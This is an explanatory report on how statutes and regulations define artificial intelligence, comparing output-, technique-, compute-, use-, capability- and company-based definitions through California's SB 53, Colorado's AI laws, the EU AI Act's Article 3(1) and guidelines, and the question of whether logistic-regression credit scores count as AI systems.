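# Defining AI in rules: by what it outputs or by how it is built

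## What a legal definition of AI does and what it can be based on

A legal definition of artificial intelligence (AI) is the passage in a statute, regulation or institutional policy that determines which systems, models or companies the rest of the text applies to. Drafters cannot take a definition from science because scientists have never agreed on one. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) lists programs called AI that play games, write prose, predict the shapes of proteins and diagnose eye disease. The term's meaning also changes over time. John McCarthy, one of the computer scientists who introduced it in 1955, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more".

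A definition can determine whether a rule applies to someone or which of its duties they owe. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, does both. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the law covers developers that train a broadly adaptable model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

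The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) uses the number of training operations to determine which companies it covers as frontier developers, and revenue to determine how much those companies must do. A company that trains a model with 10^25 operations has no duties as a frontier developer. A company that uses 2 × 10^26 operations and has revenue of $50 million must publish a report with each new model it releases and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A company that trains an identical model but has revenue of $2 billion must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

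Laws often define AI broadly, and other parts of the law limit what it covers, as the law professor Margot Kaminski observes in *Defining "AI"*, a set of slides for Colorado lawmakers. Colorado's own AI Act of 2024 is an example. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from the policy programme Aspen Digital, shows that the act's definition included almost any software that infers outputs from inputs. But the act's main duties applied only to "high-risk" systems, those with a part in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and the like.

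### Models, systems and computing power

Most current AI comes from machine learning, a family of methods that derive rules from data instead of having a programmer write them out. Machine learning produces a model, which is a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with the code that applies them. Training adjusts those numbers until the model's outputs come close to what its developer wants. Running the model, which engineers call inference, applies the finished numbers to new input.

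A system is the model plus the software that makes it usable, such as a chat window, safety filters, or a router that picks which of several models will answer. GPT-4, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is a system. The difference matters to lawyers because different firms may be responsible for each. Duties attached to the model apply to whoever trained it, but a company that has never trained a model can still have duties attached to the system.

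Training and running a model both consist of arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Total FLOP measures how much calculation a job took, while FLOP *per second* measures how fast a machine works. Writers on AI policy regularly confuse the two. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used both. According to Kaminski's slides, it required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. At its theoretical top speed, such a cluster would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the model threshold. Real clusters run slower and would take longer. The compute used to train a model and the compute used to run it are separate totals, and a rule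 can count only one of them.

### Six bases for a definition

A definition has to be based on some fact about the thing it covers. AI rules mostly rely on six kinds of fact.

- An *output-based definition* covers a system because of what it produces. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counts as AI a machine-based system that infers "how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", and the EU's AI Act uses nearly the same words.
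- A *technique-based definition* covers a system because of the method used to build it. The US defence authorization act of 2018 includes under AI "a set of techniques, including machine learning," whose purpose is to approximate a cognitive task.
- A *compute-based definition* covers a model because of the amount of calculation used to train it, as with SB 53's line at 10^26 operations.
- A *use-based definition* covers a system because of the task or decision people use it for. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to "automated decision-making technology that is used to materially influence a consequential decision".
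- A *capability-based definition* covers a model because of what tests show it can do. Executive Order 14110 singled out large models that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at dangerous tasks such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons.
- A *company-based definition* covers a developer because of its size, revenue or spending. SB 53's $500 million line is one.

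Most real rules combine several of these. SB 53 tests the breadth of the model, then the compute, then the company's revenue. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models (the AI Act's term for models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks) start with two criteria, which are more than 10^23 FLOP in training and the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. Capability can override both, so a model that meets the criteria is excluded if it turns out to be narrow, and one that doesn't meet them is included if it turns out to be general. Even the OECD's definition is mixed, because it lists outputs but uses the verb "infers" to describe how a system arrives at them.

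How a definition joins its elements matters as much as which elements it uses. Schuett favours joining them with "and", as in a rule for facial recognition systems that are used in law enforcement and rely on supervised learning (training on examples labelled with the right answer). Each added condition narrows the rule, because a system that fails any one of them falls outside it. Joining conditions with "or" widens the rule. The 2018 defence act lists five alternative descriptions of AI, and a system needs to meet only one. Mark Dalton, who wrote the entry on the act for Adams and colleagues, thinks this definition could arguably cover basic statistical models and rule-based software that few practitioners would call AI.

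### Good and bad fit

Schuett draws six requirements for a legal definition from EU and US law and from ordinary drafting practice. A definition must not be *over-inclusive*, meaning that it covers cases the rule's objective gives no reason to regulate, because that would violate the EU's principle of proportionality. It also must not be *under-inclusive*, meaning that it misses cases the objective gives reason to regulate, because the rule would then be ineffective. It should be precise, so that a given case is clearly in or out, and understandable to people without expert knowledge. Both of these requirements follow from the EU principle of legal certainty and from the US doctrine against statutes so vague that people "must necessarily guess" at their meaning. The last two requirements come from good drafting practice. A definition should be practicable, meaning that people can apply it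 with little effort and the information they typically have, and it should be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

Schuett acknowledges that the list is probably incomplete and that scoring definitions against it is subjective. Existing definitions of AI did poorly on precision and on avoiding both over-inclusion and under-inclusion. They clearly passed only on flexibility, which led Schuett to propose that regulations not use the term AI to define their scope. The requirements also conflict, since a rule that describes a technique broadly will last longer than one that describes it narrowly but will be less precise.

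New York City had an early problem with a definition that could cover too much. In 2017, the city council set up a task force to examine the city's automated decision systems (O'Shaughnessy, 2022, *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*). A city agency objected that the working definition might cover spreadsheet formulas. By the end of its eighteen months, the task force had narrowed its goal to working out which systems should be subject to oversight.

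A legal definition of AI can also be too narrow. In 2020, after the pandemic cancelled school exams, British regulators used an algorithm to derive pupils' grades from teachers' assessments and historical data. The algorithm relied on decades-old statistical methods, but it drew the complaints about bias that people usually make about modern AI, and senior civil servants resigned. A definition limited to deep learning, the technique behind most recent advances, would not have covered the algorithm.

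The British case also weakens the assumption behind the New York objection, that simple calculations are harmless. Critics made the same complaint about spreadsheets against the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 bill in the US Congress. B Cavello, writing on the bill in the handbook by Adams and colleagues, replies that spreadsheets are highly consequential when people use them to make consequential decisions. That seems right, and it means that nobody can show a definition is over-inclusive just by showing that it covers simple tools, without considering what the rule is for.

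Much of the trouble with fit comes from *proxies*. A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for what a rule is about. SB 53 is unusually explicit about its proxies, because it requires a yearly review of its definitions and names the target of each. "Frontier model" should apply to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and the proxy is 10^26 operations. "Large frontier developer" should apply to well-resourced developers, and the proxy is $500 million in revenue. Such thresholds are quick to apply and leave little to argue about. But they can stop matching their targets, either because the technology changes or because companies arrange their affairs to stay just under the threshold.

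### Four families of definitions

Adams and colleagues find that AI definitions in existing or proposed law almost always derive from one of four texts.

| Family | Founding text | Main basis | Some later texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | US defence authorization act, 2018 | Technique, and likeness to human thought or action | Advancing American AI Act, 2022 |
| AI system | OECD recommendation, 2019 | Output | US National AI Initiative Act, 2020; EU AI Act; Colorado AI Act, 2024 |
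| Automated decision system | Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill of 2019 that never passed | Use | California privacy regulations, 2025 |
| General-purpose AI | EU AI Act, as negotiators revised it after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 | Breadth of capability, often with compute as a proxy | Executive Order 14110, 2023; SB 53, 2025 |

Definitions in one family can include elements of another, and a legislature can move between families, as Colorado has just done. Its 2024 act used the OECD's wording almost unchanged. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes the new statute's shift in focus from "artificial intelligence" to "automated decision-making technology", a term from the same family as the 2019 bill. The governor signed the statute on May 14, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by the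 developer x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Lawmakers have respectable reasons to copy an existing definition of AI. A company that operates in many jurisdictions would rather work out once whether its product is AI than repeat the work in each one. The OECD writes its non-binding principles partly to harmonize national rules and encourage trade, and Congress adopted the OECD's wording in 2020 partly to reconcile federal agencies' differing definitions. Kaminski comments that harmonization is itself a policy choice, with problems as well as benefits.

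The handbook's editors, who interviewed legislative staff, report that drafters reused wording, unchanged or lightly edited, in laws with very different goals, and had little awareness of the assumptions behind it. Reusing the 2018 defence definition, for example, can cause problems. Congress wrote it so that the Department of Defense could coordinate its AI programmes and justify spending on them. Breadth is convenient for that purpose but is a defect in a law that decides whom a regulator may fine.

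### Three tests of stability and four test systems

A *stable definition* still covers what its rule was made for as the technology changes, without being amended. Stability has mattered more in the United States since 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Adams and colleagues conclude that legislators now have to get definitions right in the statute itself. Three questions test whether a definition is stable.

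The coverage test is whether a definition keeps covering what the rule was made for. It applies Schuett's concern with over- and under-inclusion again some years later. The OECD's 2019 wording listed "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" and, as O'Shaughnessy pointed out in 2022, arguably left out systems that generate content. Within weeks, ChatGPT made such systems famous, and the OECD later added the word "content".

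Repackaging a product, which changes how it reaches people but not what it does, should not change whether a definition of AI covers it. A company might build a separate application into an office suite, rename it, or split one program into several parts that call on each other. If such a change moves the product out of a rule's reach, the definition depends on packaging. A change of use, however, ought to affect whether many rules apply, for example when a bank takes a tool for sorting letters and starts sorting loan applicants with it.

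*Can someone still determine the answer from available facts?* The verification test is close to Schuett's practicability, but adds the question of who holds the facts. California's yearly review of SB 53 must consider whether developers can know before training that the law will cover them, how complex the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A developer might be able to tell whether a definition applies while a regulator or customer has no way to check.

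Four systems will serve as test cases for the definitions in the sections that follow.

A word processor's grammar checker underlines a faulty sentence and offers a better one. Older checkers use rules that linguists wrote by hand, while newer ones may pass the sentence to a language model and return a full rewrite. The writer sees much the same underline either way, and may never have chosen to turn the feature on.

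The *credit score* comes from logistic regression, a statistical method much older than the current wave of AI. A lender takes facts about an applicant, x₁ to xₙ, such as income and missed payments, and multiplies each by a weight. It adds the results and a constant to get a total, z, and converts z into a probability of default with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The weights come from data on past loans. The model may consist of only a dozen numbers, but its output can determine whether a family gets a mortgage.

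In distillation, a developer has a large model answer many questions, then trains a small model to give similar answers. Training this small model, called a *distilled model*, takes far less computation than training the large one did, yet the distilled model can gain much of the large model's ability.

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions. The *assembled agent* is one that a small firm builds from a model whose weights anyone can download. The firm writes software that gives the model a goal, lets it run code, browse the web and send messages, and feeds the result of each action back to it until the job is done. The firm has not trained any model, and the model's developer may not know that the agent exists.

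## Definitions by technique and the EU's general definition of an AI system

There is a good case for defining AI by how engineers build it. Developers know which methods they used, even when they can only guess what customers will do with the product. They choose those methods before any harm occurs, so a rule based on method can impose duties before a product goes on sale. Some methods, especially machine learning, produce systems whose workings people cannot follow and whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, which is a large part of why legislators want rules for AI.

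Developers know which methods they use, but they may not know whether the law counts a method as AI, because computer scientists have no agreed classification of AI techniques. Trincado Castán (2024), in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, divides the field into symbolic systems, for which people encode knowledge as rules, and data-driven systems, which derive their models from examples, but warns that this division is an oversimplification. Some techniques can fall on either side depending on how a programmer implements them, and many products combine the two. Outsiders may not even know which methods a product uses. A writer looking at an underlined sentence, for example, cannot tell whether a linguist's rule or a language model flagged it. It is therefore hard to verify whether a product meets a technique-based definition unless someone makes the developer disclose its methods.

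The point about timing is stronger. A system's method stays the same when a company renames the product or moves it into an office suite, and a distilled model is a product of machine learning just like the large model it was distilled from. But the method also stays the same when a customer uses a harmless tool to cause harm, so technique alone is a poor guide to how much damage a system can do.

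Trincado Castán illustrates opacity with a spam filter that learned from past emails. It may give a high weight to "click", which makes sense, but also to "will" or "visit", for reasons nobody can state. MYCIN, a medical program from 1972, used rules supplied by doctors, and people could trace its diagnoses to them. But a system can have too many hand-written rules for anyone to follow. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) reports one scholar's argument that complex rule-based systems can carry risks typical of AI, including a lack of transparency.

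Transparent methods can do harm too. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared several kinds of credit model on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. One measure was the disparate-impact ratio, which divides the rate of favourable outcomes in a disadvantaged group by the rate among everyone else, so that 1 means parity. A logistic regression, which anyone can inspect, scored 0.67 even though it used no sensitive attributes. A neural network was more accurate but scored 0.58. This gap gives some support to regulating by technique, but most of the neural network's disparity was also present in the logistic regression.

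### The 2021 list of techniques

The European Commission relied on technique when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its definition covered software that could generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions, provided that the developer had used a technique listed in Annex I. The annex had three groups:

- machine learning, including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning
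- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems
- "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods"

Most of the trouble came from the statistical group, because almost any program searches for something, calculates a statistic or looks for the best of several options. Glauner (2021) complained in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* that the annex turned "almost all existing and future software" into AI. Glauner added that signal processing, a neighbouring field, had never attracted such broad regulation.

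Floridi (2023), in *On the Brussels-Washington Consensus About the Legal Definition of Artificial Intelligence*, agreed that the annex "essentially covers everything" but did not object to that. Floridi worried instead that manufacturers might remove clever software from fridges and washing machines, or stop adding it, to avoid the Act.

Companies and trade bodies such as Intel, IBM and DigitalEurope told the Commission that the definition was too broad, according to Trincado Castán, while the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was among those who found it too narrow. People who wanted a broad law argued that ordinary software poses much the same risks as AI, and some suggested calling it a "Software Act". Their opponents pointed to the cost of compliance, for which disputed estimates ranged from about €5,000 to €400,000. Some also complained that a closed list would miss techniques not yet invented.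 A list can be too broad and too narrow at once, because "statistical approaches" covers too much today and a list of known methods leaves out unknown ones. The proposal let the Commission update the annex, but a definition that needs regular updating isn't stable in the sense used here.

During the negotiations, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the statistical group and kept the other two. The European Parliament's version named no techniques. The final Act has no annex of techniques, and its Article 3(1) closely follows the OECD's revised 2023 definition.

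### The seven elements of Article 3(1)

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* divide Article 3(1) into seven elements. The Commission published the guidelines in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

| Wording of Article 3(1) | The Commission's reading | What it leaves out |
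|---|---|---|
| "a machine-based system" | Any hardware and software, including quantum computers and biological systems that compute | Nothing that runs on a computer |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from people; a system that needs typed input qualifies if nobody specifies its exact output | Wholly manual systems |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | The system may keep learning in use, but "may" makes this optional | Nothing |
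| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that a developer codes in, or that someone can deduce from the system's behaviour | Very little |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | The developer used AI techniques to build the system | Software that only executes people's own rules |
| "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Four broad categories, some of which ordinary software also produces | Very little |
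| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Effects on objects, data or digital spaces | Passive systems |

A simple electronic thermostat shows how little most of these elements exclude. It runs on a machine, switches the boiler on without anyone's help, has an objective (20 degrees, say) and makes a decision that changes a physical environment. It doesn't adapt, but the definition doesn't require it to. Only the word "infers" excludes the thermostat, because a person wrote its one rule, so the definition's scope depends largely on what "infers" means.

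### How the technique test came back

Engineers use "inference" to mean running a finished model. If it meant that in Article 3(1), the definition would be based almost purely on outputs. The European Commission at first seems to read the definition this way in its guidelines. It explains in paragraph 19 that the reference to autonomy concerns a system's ability to interact with its surroundings, "rather than a choice of a specific technique".

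Technique comes up again nine paragraphs later, in a discussion of recital 12. (A recital is a passage in a law's preamble that helps courts interpret the law but imposes no duties itself.) Paragraph 28 distinguishes two ideas in the recital: the process of obtaining outputs, which occurs mainly while people use the system, and the ability to derive models or algorithms from data, which relates mainly to the period when developers build it. Paragraph 29 concludes that "infers how to generate outputs" refers to building, when a system "derives outputs through AI techniques enabling inferencing". Paragraphs 30 and 31 use the recital to identify those techniques as machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches.

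These are two of the three groups in the old annex, and part of the third is also included. Paragraph 39 lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches, whereas the 2021 proposal placed them in the statistical group. The only entries still missing are statistical approaches as such and Bayesian estimation.

The technique test has therefore returned. The Parliament and the Council put the techniques into recital 12, and the Commission then made them part of the meaning of "infers". Anyone who wants to know whether a product is an AI system must now ask how its developer built it. The new version should last longer than the annex would have, because the relevant techniques in the recital "include" the two groups, which leaves room for others.

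The boundary is poorly drawn for logic-based systems, though. Recital 12 excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". *AI Act for the Working Programmer* concludes that the Act does not cover traditional rule-based software, even when it is complex and the stakes are high, with a possible exception for expert systems that reason from a large store of knowledge. But the Commission gives "classical language processing models based on grammatical knowledge" as an example of logic-based AI. A grammar checker that uses a language model is plainly an AI system, but one made entirely of linguists' rules seems to fit both the Commission's example and the exclusion.

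### Four exclusions

The European Commission describes four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition even though some of them can infer "in a narrow manner".

- *Mathematical optimisation* covers systems that speed up or approximate established calculations. Weather forecasters, for example, use machine learning to approximate turbulence or the physics of clouds, which makes forecasts faster. Satellite operators use it to predict network traffic and allocate bandwidth.
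- *Basic data processing* means following explicit instructions without any learning, reasoning or modelling. Examples are a database query for last month's buyers, a spreadsheet without AI features and a dashboard of sales figures.
- *Classical heuristics* are experience-based methods for finding good enough solutions. The example is a chess program that looks ahead on the assumption that each side will choose its best move, and evaluates positions without having learned from data.
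- *Simple prediction* covers systems whose performance "a basic statistical learning rule" could match, such as one that always predicts the historical average of a share price.

Only the exclusion of basic data processing clearly follows from a test of technique. The Commission excludes the weather and satellite systems because of their purpose, even though they use machine learning, which it counts as an AI technique. The excluded chess program relies on search, which is an AI technique under paragraph 39. Simple prediction systems are excluded because of their performance. Read literally, that exclusion would cover a neural network that predicts no better than an average, so a developer could avoid the definition by building a model that performs poorly.

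The Commission also suggests that use "in consolidated manner for many years" is one indication that a system does only basic data processing. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) calls this reasoning bizarre and argues that the length of use should be irrelevant. The criterion also makes the definition unstable. The first neural network dates from 1958, and an influential paper on training networks with several layers appeared in 1986. If familiarity takes a method out of the definition, the law will stop covering techniques once they are in wide use. McCarthy made roughly the same complaint about everyday speech.

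### Is a credit score an AI system?

These details matter to lenders because they affect whether logistic regression counts as AI. According to the *Joint Industry Statement on AI Definition* (2024), from the European Banking Federation and other financial bodies, credit scores mostly come from traditional statistical techniques such as logistic regression and decision trees. The Act treats AI systems that score people's credit as high-risk and attaches heavy duties to them. If logistic regression isn't AI, many credit scores fall outside this category even though it seems to describe them.

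On the words of Article 3(1) alone, the credit score looks like an AI system. To fit it, a lender takes past loans, sets yᵢ to 1 if borrower i defaulted and 0 if not, and has a computer find the weights that maximise

Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)],

where pᵢ is the probability of default that the formula gives for that borrower. The sum is an explicit objective, and repaid and defaulted loans are labelled examples. This is supervised learning as the Commission describes it, on a small scale. Once the weights are final, the lender enters an applicant's details and gets a prediction that no person specified, and the prediction affects who gets a loan. That makes six elements, and adaptiveness is optional.

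Paragraph 42 of the European Commission's guidelines excludes from the definition of an AI system those that speed up or approximate long-established "optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Many in finance took this to mean that regression is excluded. According to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a law-firm commentary, the clarification "could be very impactful", since lenders often use regression to assess credit risk.

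But the grammar of the sentence supports a different reading. Regression appears as an example of the methods that an excluded system accelerates, and a lender's score is itself a regression rather than a way to accelerate one. The ICCL reads the paragraph this way and cites paragraph 45 in support, which distinguishes adjustments that improve computational performance from adjustments to a system's "decision making models". Fitting a credit score adjusts a decision-making model. The Commission's weather and satellite examples also fit this reading. However, the remark about methods in use for many years fits the banks' reading better, because regression is old, while using machine learning to speed up physics calculations is recent.

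The muddle may reflect how the text was drafted. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that the guidelines came out late because Commission departments disagreed about whether logistic regression for credit scoring should be covered.

The fullest argument for exclusion comes from the German Association of Actuaries, DAV (2026). It concerns generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, and it finds that these models fail three of the seven elements. They lack autonomy because experts specify the equation in advance, they do not adapt in use, and they do not infer in the relevant sense because the equation fixes every possible output. The association illustrates this with a motor insurance model:

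log(μ) = β₀ + β₁·Age + β₂·Mileage + β₃·Regional class + β₄·Type class

Here μ is the expected number of claims. Unlike a weight in a neural network, β₃ can be interpreted directly. With the association's illustrative value of 0.18, each step up in regional class multiplies expected claims by e^0.18, or about 1.2, whatever the driver's age.

The example shows that such models are transparent, but it is less convincing as a reading of the Act. Under the guidelines, adaptiveness is optional, and a system that takes manual input and produces an output nobody specified has enough autonomy. As for inference, experts choose the form of the equation, but in practice the coefficients come from data, and the association itself describes updating a model as "a new statistical estimation". Recital 12 refers to "learning, reasoning or modelling", and any one of these is enough on the ICCL's reading. It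 is hard to see how fitting a statistical model to data would not count as modelling.

Some who want regression left out have asked for changes to the law. The European Central Bank (2026) proposed in March 2026 that the EU expressly exclude generalised linear models from high-risk AI when lenders use them alone for credit scoring. It argued that a small, stable set of parameters fully explains how these models work, and that banks already face extensive supervision. The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, made a similar request for models under human supervision, according to the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2026).

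The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, prompted these requests. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) reports that the EU adopted it in June 2026 and that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, will apply from December 2, 2027. The Luxembourg bankers' association, ABBL, had complained that the definition of an AI system remained unchanged and left the financial sector uncertain. EIOPA's *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026) renewed the request on July 10, which suggests that the final package had not settled the matter for insurers either.

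Later Commission guidance has not settled whether a lender's logistic regression is an AI system. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), from May, discuss credit scoring for sixteen paragraphs without naming a technique. One example of a high-risk system is an AI system that creates a numerical representation of someone's creditworthiness from payment behaviour and income, to support decisions on mortgages or consumer credit. A logistic regression does this, but the example covers it only if it is an AI system. The companion *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) refer readers back to the 2025 guidelines for that question.

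The May draft weakens the argument from transparency. In it, the Commission explains that credit scoring is on the high-risk list because a score often determines access to essential services and because of the risk of discrimination. Both concerns apply to a regression. In Alcarva's comparison, a correction called reweighing, which changes how much each past application counts in training, raised the disparate-impact ratio to 0.85 and reduced accuracy only slightly. A lender that never has to test for disparities may never look for such a correction. Existing supervision only partly makes up for this, since the European Central Bank notes that banking supervisors generally do not share the mandate or priorities of the authorities that enforce the AI Act.

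As the Act stands, the better reading is that the credit score is covered, though a court could disagree. The DAV warns that if the Act imposes the same duties on a regression as on a neural network, companies lose a reason to choose the model they can explain. That would be a good reason for lighter duties on transparent models, but it doesn't show that these models are not AI systems.

### The US defence definition of 2018

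Congress took a looser approach to technique in the defence authorization act of 2018. One of the act's five alternative descriptions of AI is based on technique. It covers techniques that imitate thinking, with machine learning only as an example.

The other four describe systems. One covers systems that work in unpredictable circumstances with little human oversight, or that learn from experience. Another, which Schuett quotes in a survey of existing definitions, covers systems that solve tasks requiring "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical ...". A third covers systems "designed to think or act like a human", and it too mentions a technique, neural networks. The last covers systems designed to act rationally, such as software agents and robots.

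The credit score probably qualifies as AI under the American definition. Judging whether a stranger will repay a loan is a cognitive task when a bank officer does it, and a regression approximates the officer's judgement. A grammar checker made of hand-written rules probably qualifies too, because correcting prose takes thought. The American definition avoids the EU's disputes over regression and hand-written rules, mostly because it has no exclusions. It is also likely to stay usable as techniques change, since it doesn't depend on a fixed list of them. But it is imprecise, because the act contains no test for when a task stops being cognitive, as adding up a column of figures did once machines took it over.

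The drafting is also inconsistent, because AI is a system in four of the descriptions but a set of techniques in the technique-based one. This does no harm when a department is counting its own projects, but a regulator would need to know which product "AI" referred to.

### Testing definitions against examples

Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues (2024), in *How VADER is your AI?*, tried to assess definitions systematically. VADER stands for "validated as appropriately-defined for regulation". They compiled examples of AI techniques, of computing that is not AI, and of work from other fields such as statistics and engineering. The AI examples came from a standard textbook and a university curriculum. A good definition should include all of the AI examples and none of the others. It should also use objective and unambiguous terms, favour no part of the market and avoid naming technologies that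 may become obsolete.

These requirements form seven premises. A definition poses a "critical risk" if it favours part of the market or covers either kind of non-AI example. It needs revision if it breaks only other premises, and it is appropriate for regulation if it breaks none.

| Definition | Main faults found |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Covers non-AI examples; misses generative AI |
| OECD, 2023 | Covers non-AI examples |
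| US Algorithmic Accountability Act, 2023 version | Covers non-AI examples; misses some AI techniques |
| US Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Covers non-AI examples; misses generative AI |
| EU AI Act, 2021 proposal | Covers non-AI examples |
| UK private member's bill, 2023 | Covers non-AI examples; relies on the subjective term "cognitive abilities" |
| Brazilian Senate bill, 2023 | Misses search, problem solving and generative AI |

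None of the seven definitions passed. The study counts five as critical risks. Its summary table marks the EU proposal only as needing revision, but by the study's own rules and discussion the proposal is a sixth critical risk, because "statistical approaches" and "search and optimization methods" cover work that isn't AI. The OECD's wording covered thermostats and even the governor of a steam engine, a mechanical device that regulates speed. The executive order mentioned techniques, but they included "computational" ones, so the list didn't narrow the definition.

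The Brazilian bill's definition was the only one to exclude the non-AI examples, and it did so by naming machine learning and logic or knowledge representation. For definitions that include those examples, Bezerra and colleagues recommend a list of techniques found only in AI. The Brazilian result is evidence that naming techniques can exclude ordinary software. But the recommendation is hard to reconcile with their requirement that a definition avoid technologies that may become obsolete, since someone would have to add each new technique to the list.

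Fit in Schuett's sense also differs from what the study measures, which is whether a definition matches what computer scientists call AI, whatever the rule is for. The study places statistical methods that assume a particular model of how the data arose, including ordinary logistic regression, outside computing altogether. By that standard, a law on unfair lending would be defective because it covered credit scores produced by logistic regression.

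The researchers did not score the final Article 3(1). Its wording is close to the OECD's 2023 text, which they rated a critical risk, while the techniques in recital 12 are nearly the same as those in the Brazilian bill. The article's score would probably depend on whether the assessor read the recital and how the assessor judged the Commission's decision to count "search and optimisation methods" as AI, since the study criticised the 2021 annex for using almost the same words.

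## Definitions by output: systems that generate new content

Lawmakers who regulate generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code) have mostly defined it by its output, because whether a developer fitted a regression or trained a neural network matters little for a rule about forged recordings or machine-written news. There are three good arguments for this approach. First, deception, forgery and unacknowledged authorship are harms that come from outputs. Second, users can see an output even when they know nothing about the method. Third, a word like "image" still fits after engineers replace one kind of image generator with another, as they have done more than once in the past decade.

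All three arguments need qualifying, and the EU's rules on synthetic content show why.

### Harm, visibility and changes of method

Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026. Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to mark synthetic content in a way that software can read. This duty mostly does not depend on harm, since a birthday poem needs a mark as much as a fake ministerial statement. Article 50(4) is more closely tied to harm. It requires deployers, the people and firms that use AI systems professionally, to put visible labels on deepfakes and some published text.

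Whether a file is a deepfake depends partly on its subject and its audience. The European Commission's FAQ page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives three conditions. The image, audio or video must closely resemble its subject, the subject must be something that exists or plausibly could exist, and the content must falsely appear authentic. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *EU AI Act News* (2026) that "could exist" extends the definition considerably. Whether content falsely appears authentic depends on the audience. Cinema-goers do not expect a film's background scenery to be real, but the same footage might deceive people in a news bulletin.

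The rule on text depends even less on the output. Deployers must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it and either a competent person has reviewed its substance or an editor has controlled it. Two deployers who publish identical articles can therefore have different duties. Harms from deception and mistaken authorship arise from what readers wrongly believe about an output, so the output is only a proxy for them. The output isn't even a proxy for some other harms. For example, a credit score is a short number, and the harm to the applicant is being refused a mortgage.

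The argument from visibility has a similar weakness, because people can see an output without knowing that AI produced it. In guidelines published on July 20, 2026, the European Commission (2026) says that people find it increasingly hard to tell whether they are dealing with an AI system or a human being. Article 50(2) exists because of this difficulty. Providers must mark their output and also supply a way to detect the marks, which would be pointless if readers could recognise synthetic text by looking.

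The visibility of outputs is a better argument for defining AI by output when the definition applies to a whole system. A regulator can establish that a product generates images by asking it for one, without the developer's help. Tracing a single picture back to the product that made it is much harder.

The words "image" and "text" keep their meaning when methods change, but statutes rarely rely on such words alone, and a single added word can make an output-based definition depend on method. Article 50(2), for example, applies only to an AI system as Article 3(1) defines it, which brings back the question of technique. California's wording refers to training data.

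### "Derived synthetic", "synthetic" and "new"

Executive Order 14110 defined generative AI as models that emulate the structure and characteristics of "input data" to generate "derived synthetic content". California adapted this wording for its AI Transparency Act. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.1*, as it stood in May 2025, covers any AI that "can generate" such content, including text, images, video and audio, that "emulates the structure and characteristics of ...". Changing "input" to "training" removes an ambiguity, because "input" could also mean what the user types.

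This wording covers systems that can generate content resembling their training data. A model trained on photographs, for example, qualifies because its pictures look like photographs. The definition fits models that learn by imitation, but it fits less well once developers also train them by reward, for instance by reinforcing computer code that passes a test, because a successful answer need not resemble any example. Such a model can still produce text like its training text, so the phrase "can generate" probably keeps it covered. But outsiders cannot check the resemblance because they have no access to the training data, which reduces the advantage of defining AI by something visible.

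The California act also defines which companies it covers. A "covered provider" is someone who produces a publicly accessible generative system with more than 1,000,000 monthly visitors or users. A firm that offered one model through several separate products, each with 600,000 users, might argue that none of them exceeds the threshold, even though the model reaches millions of people.

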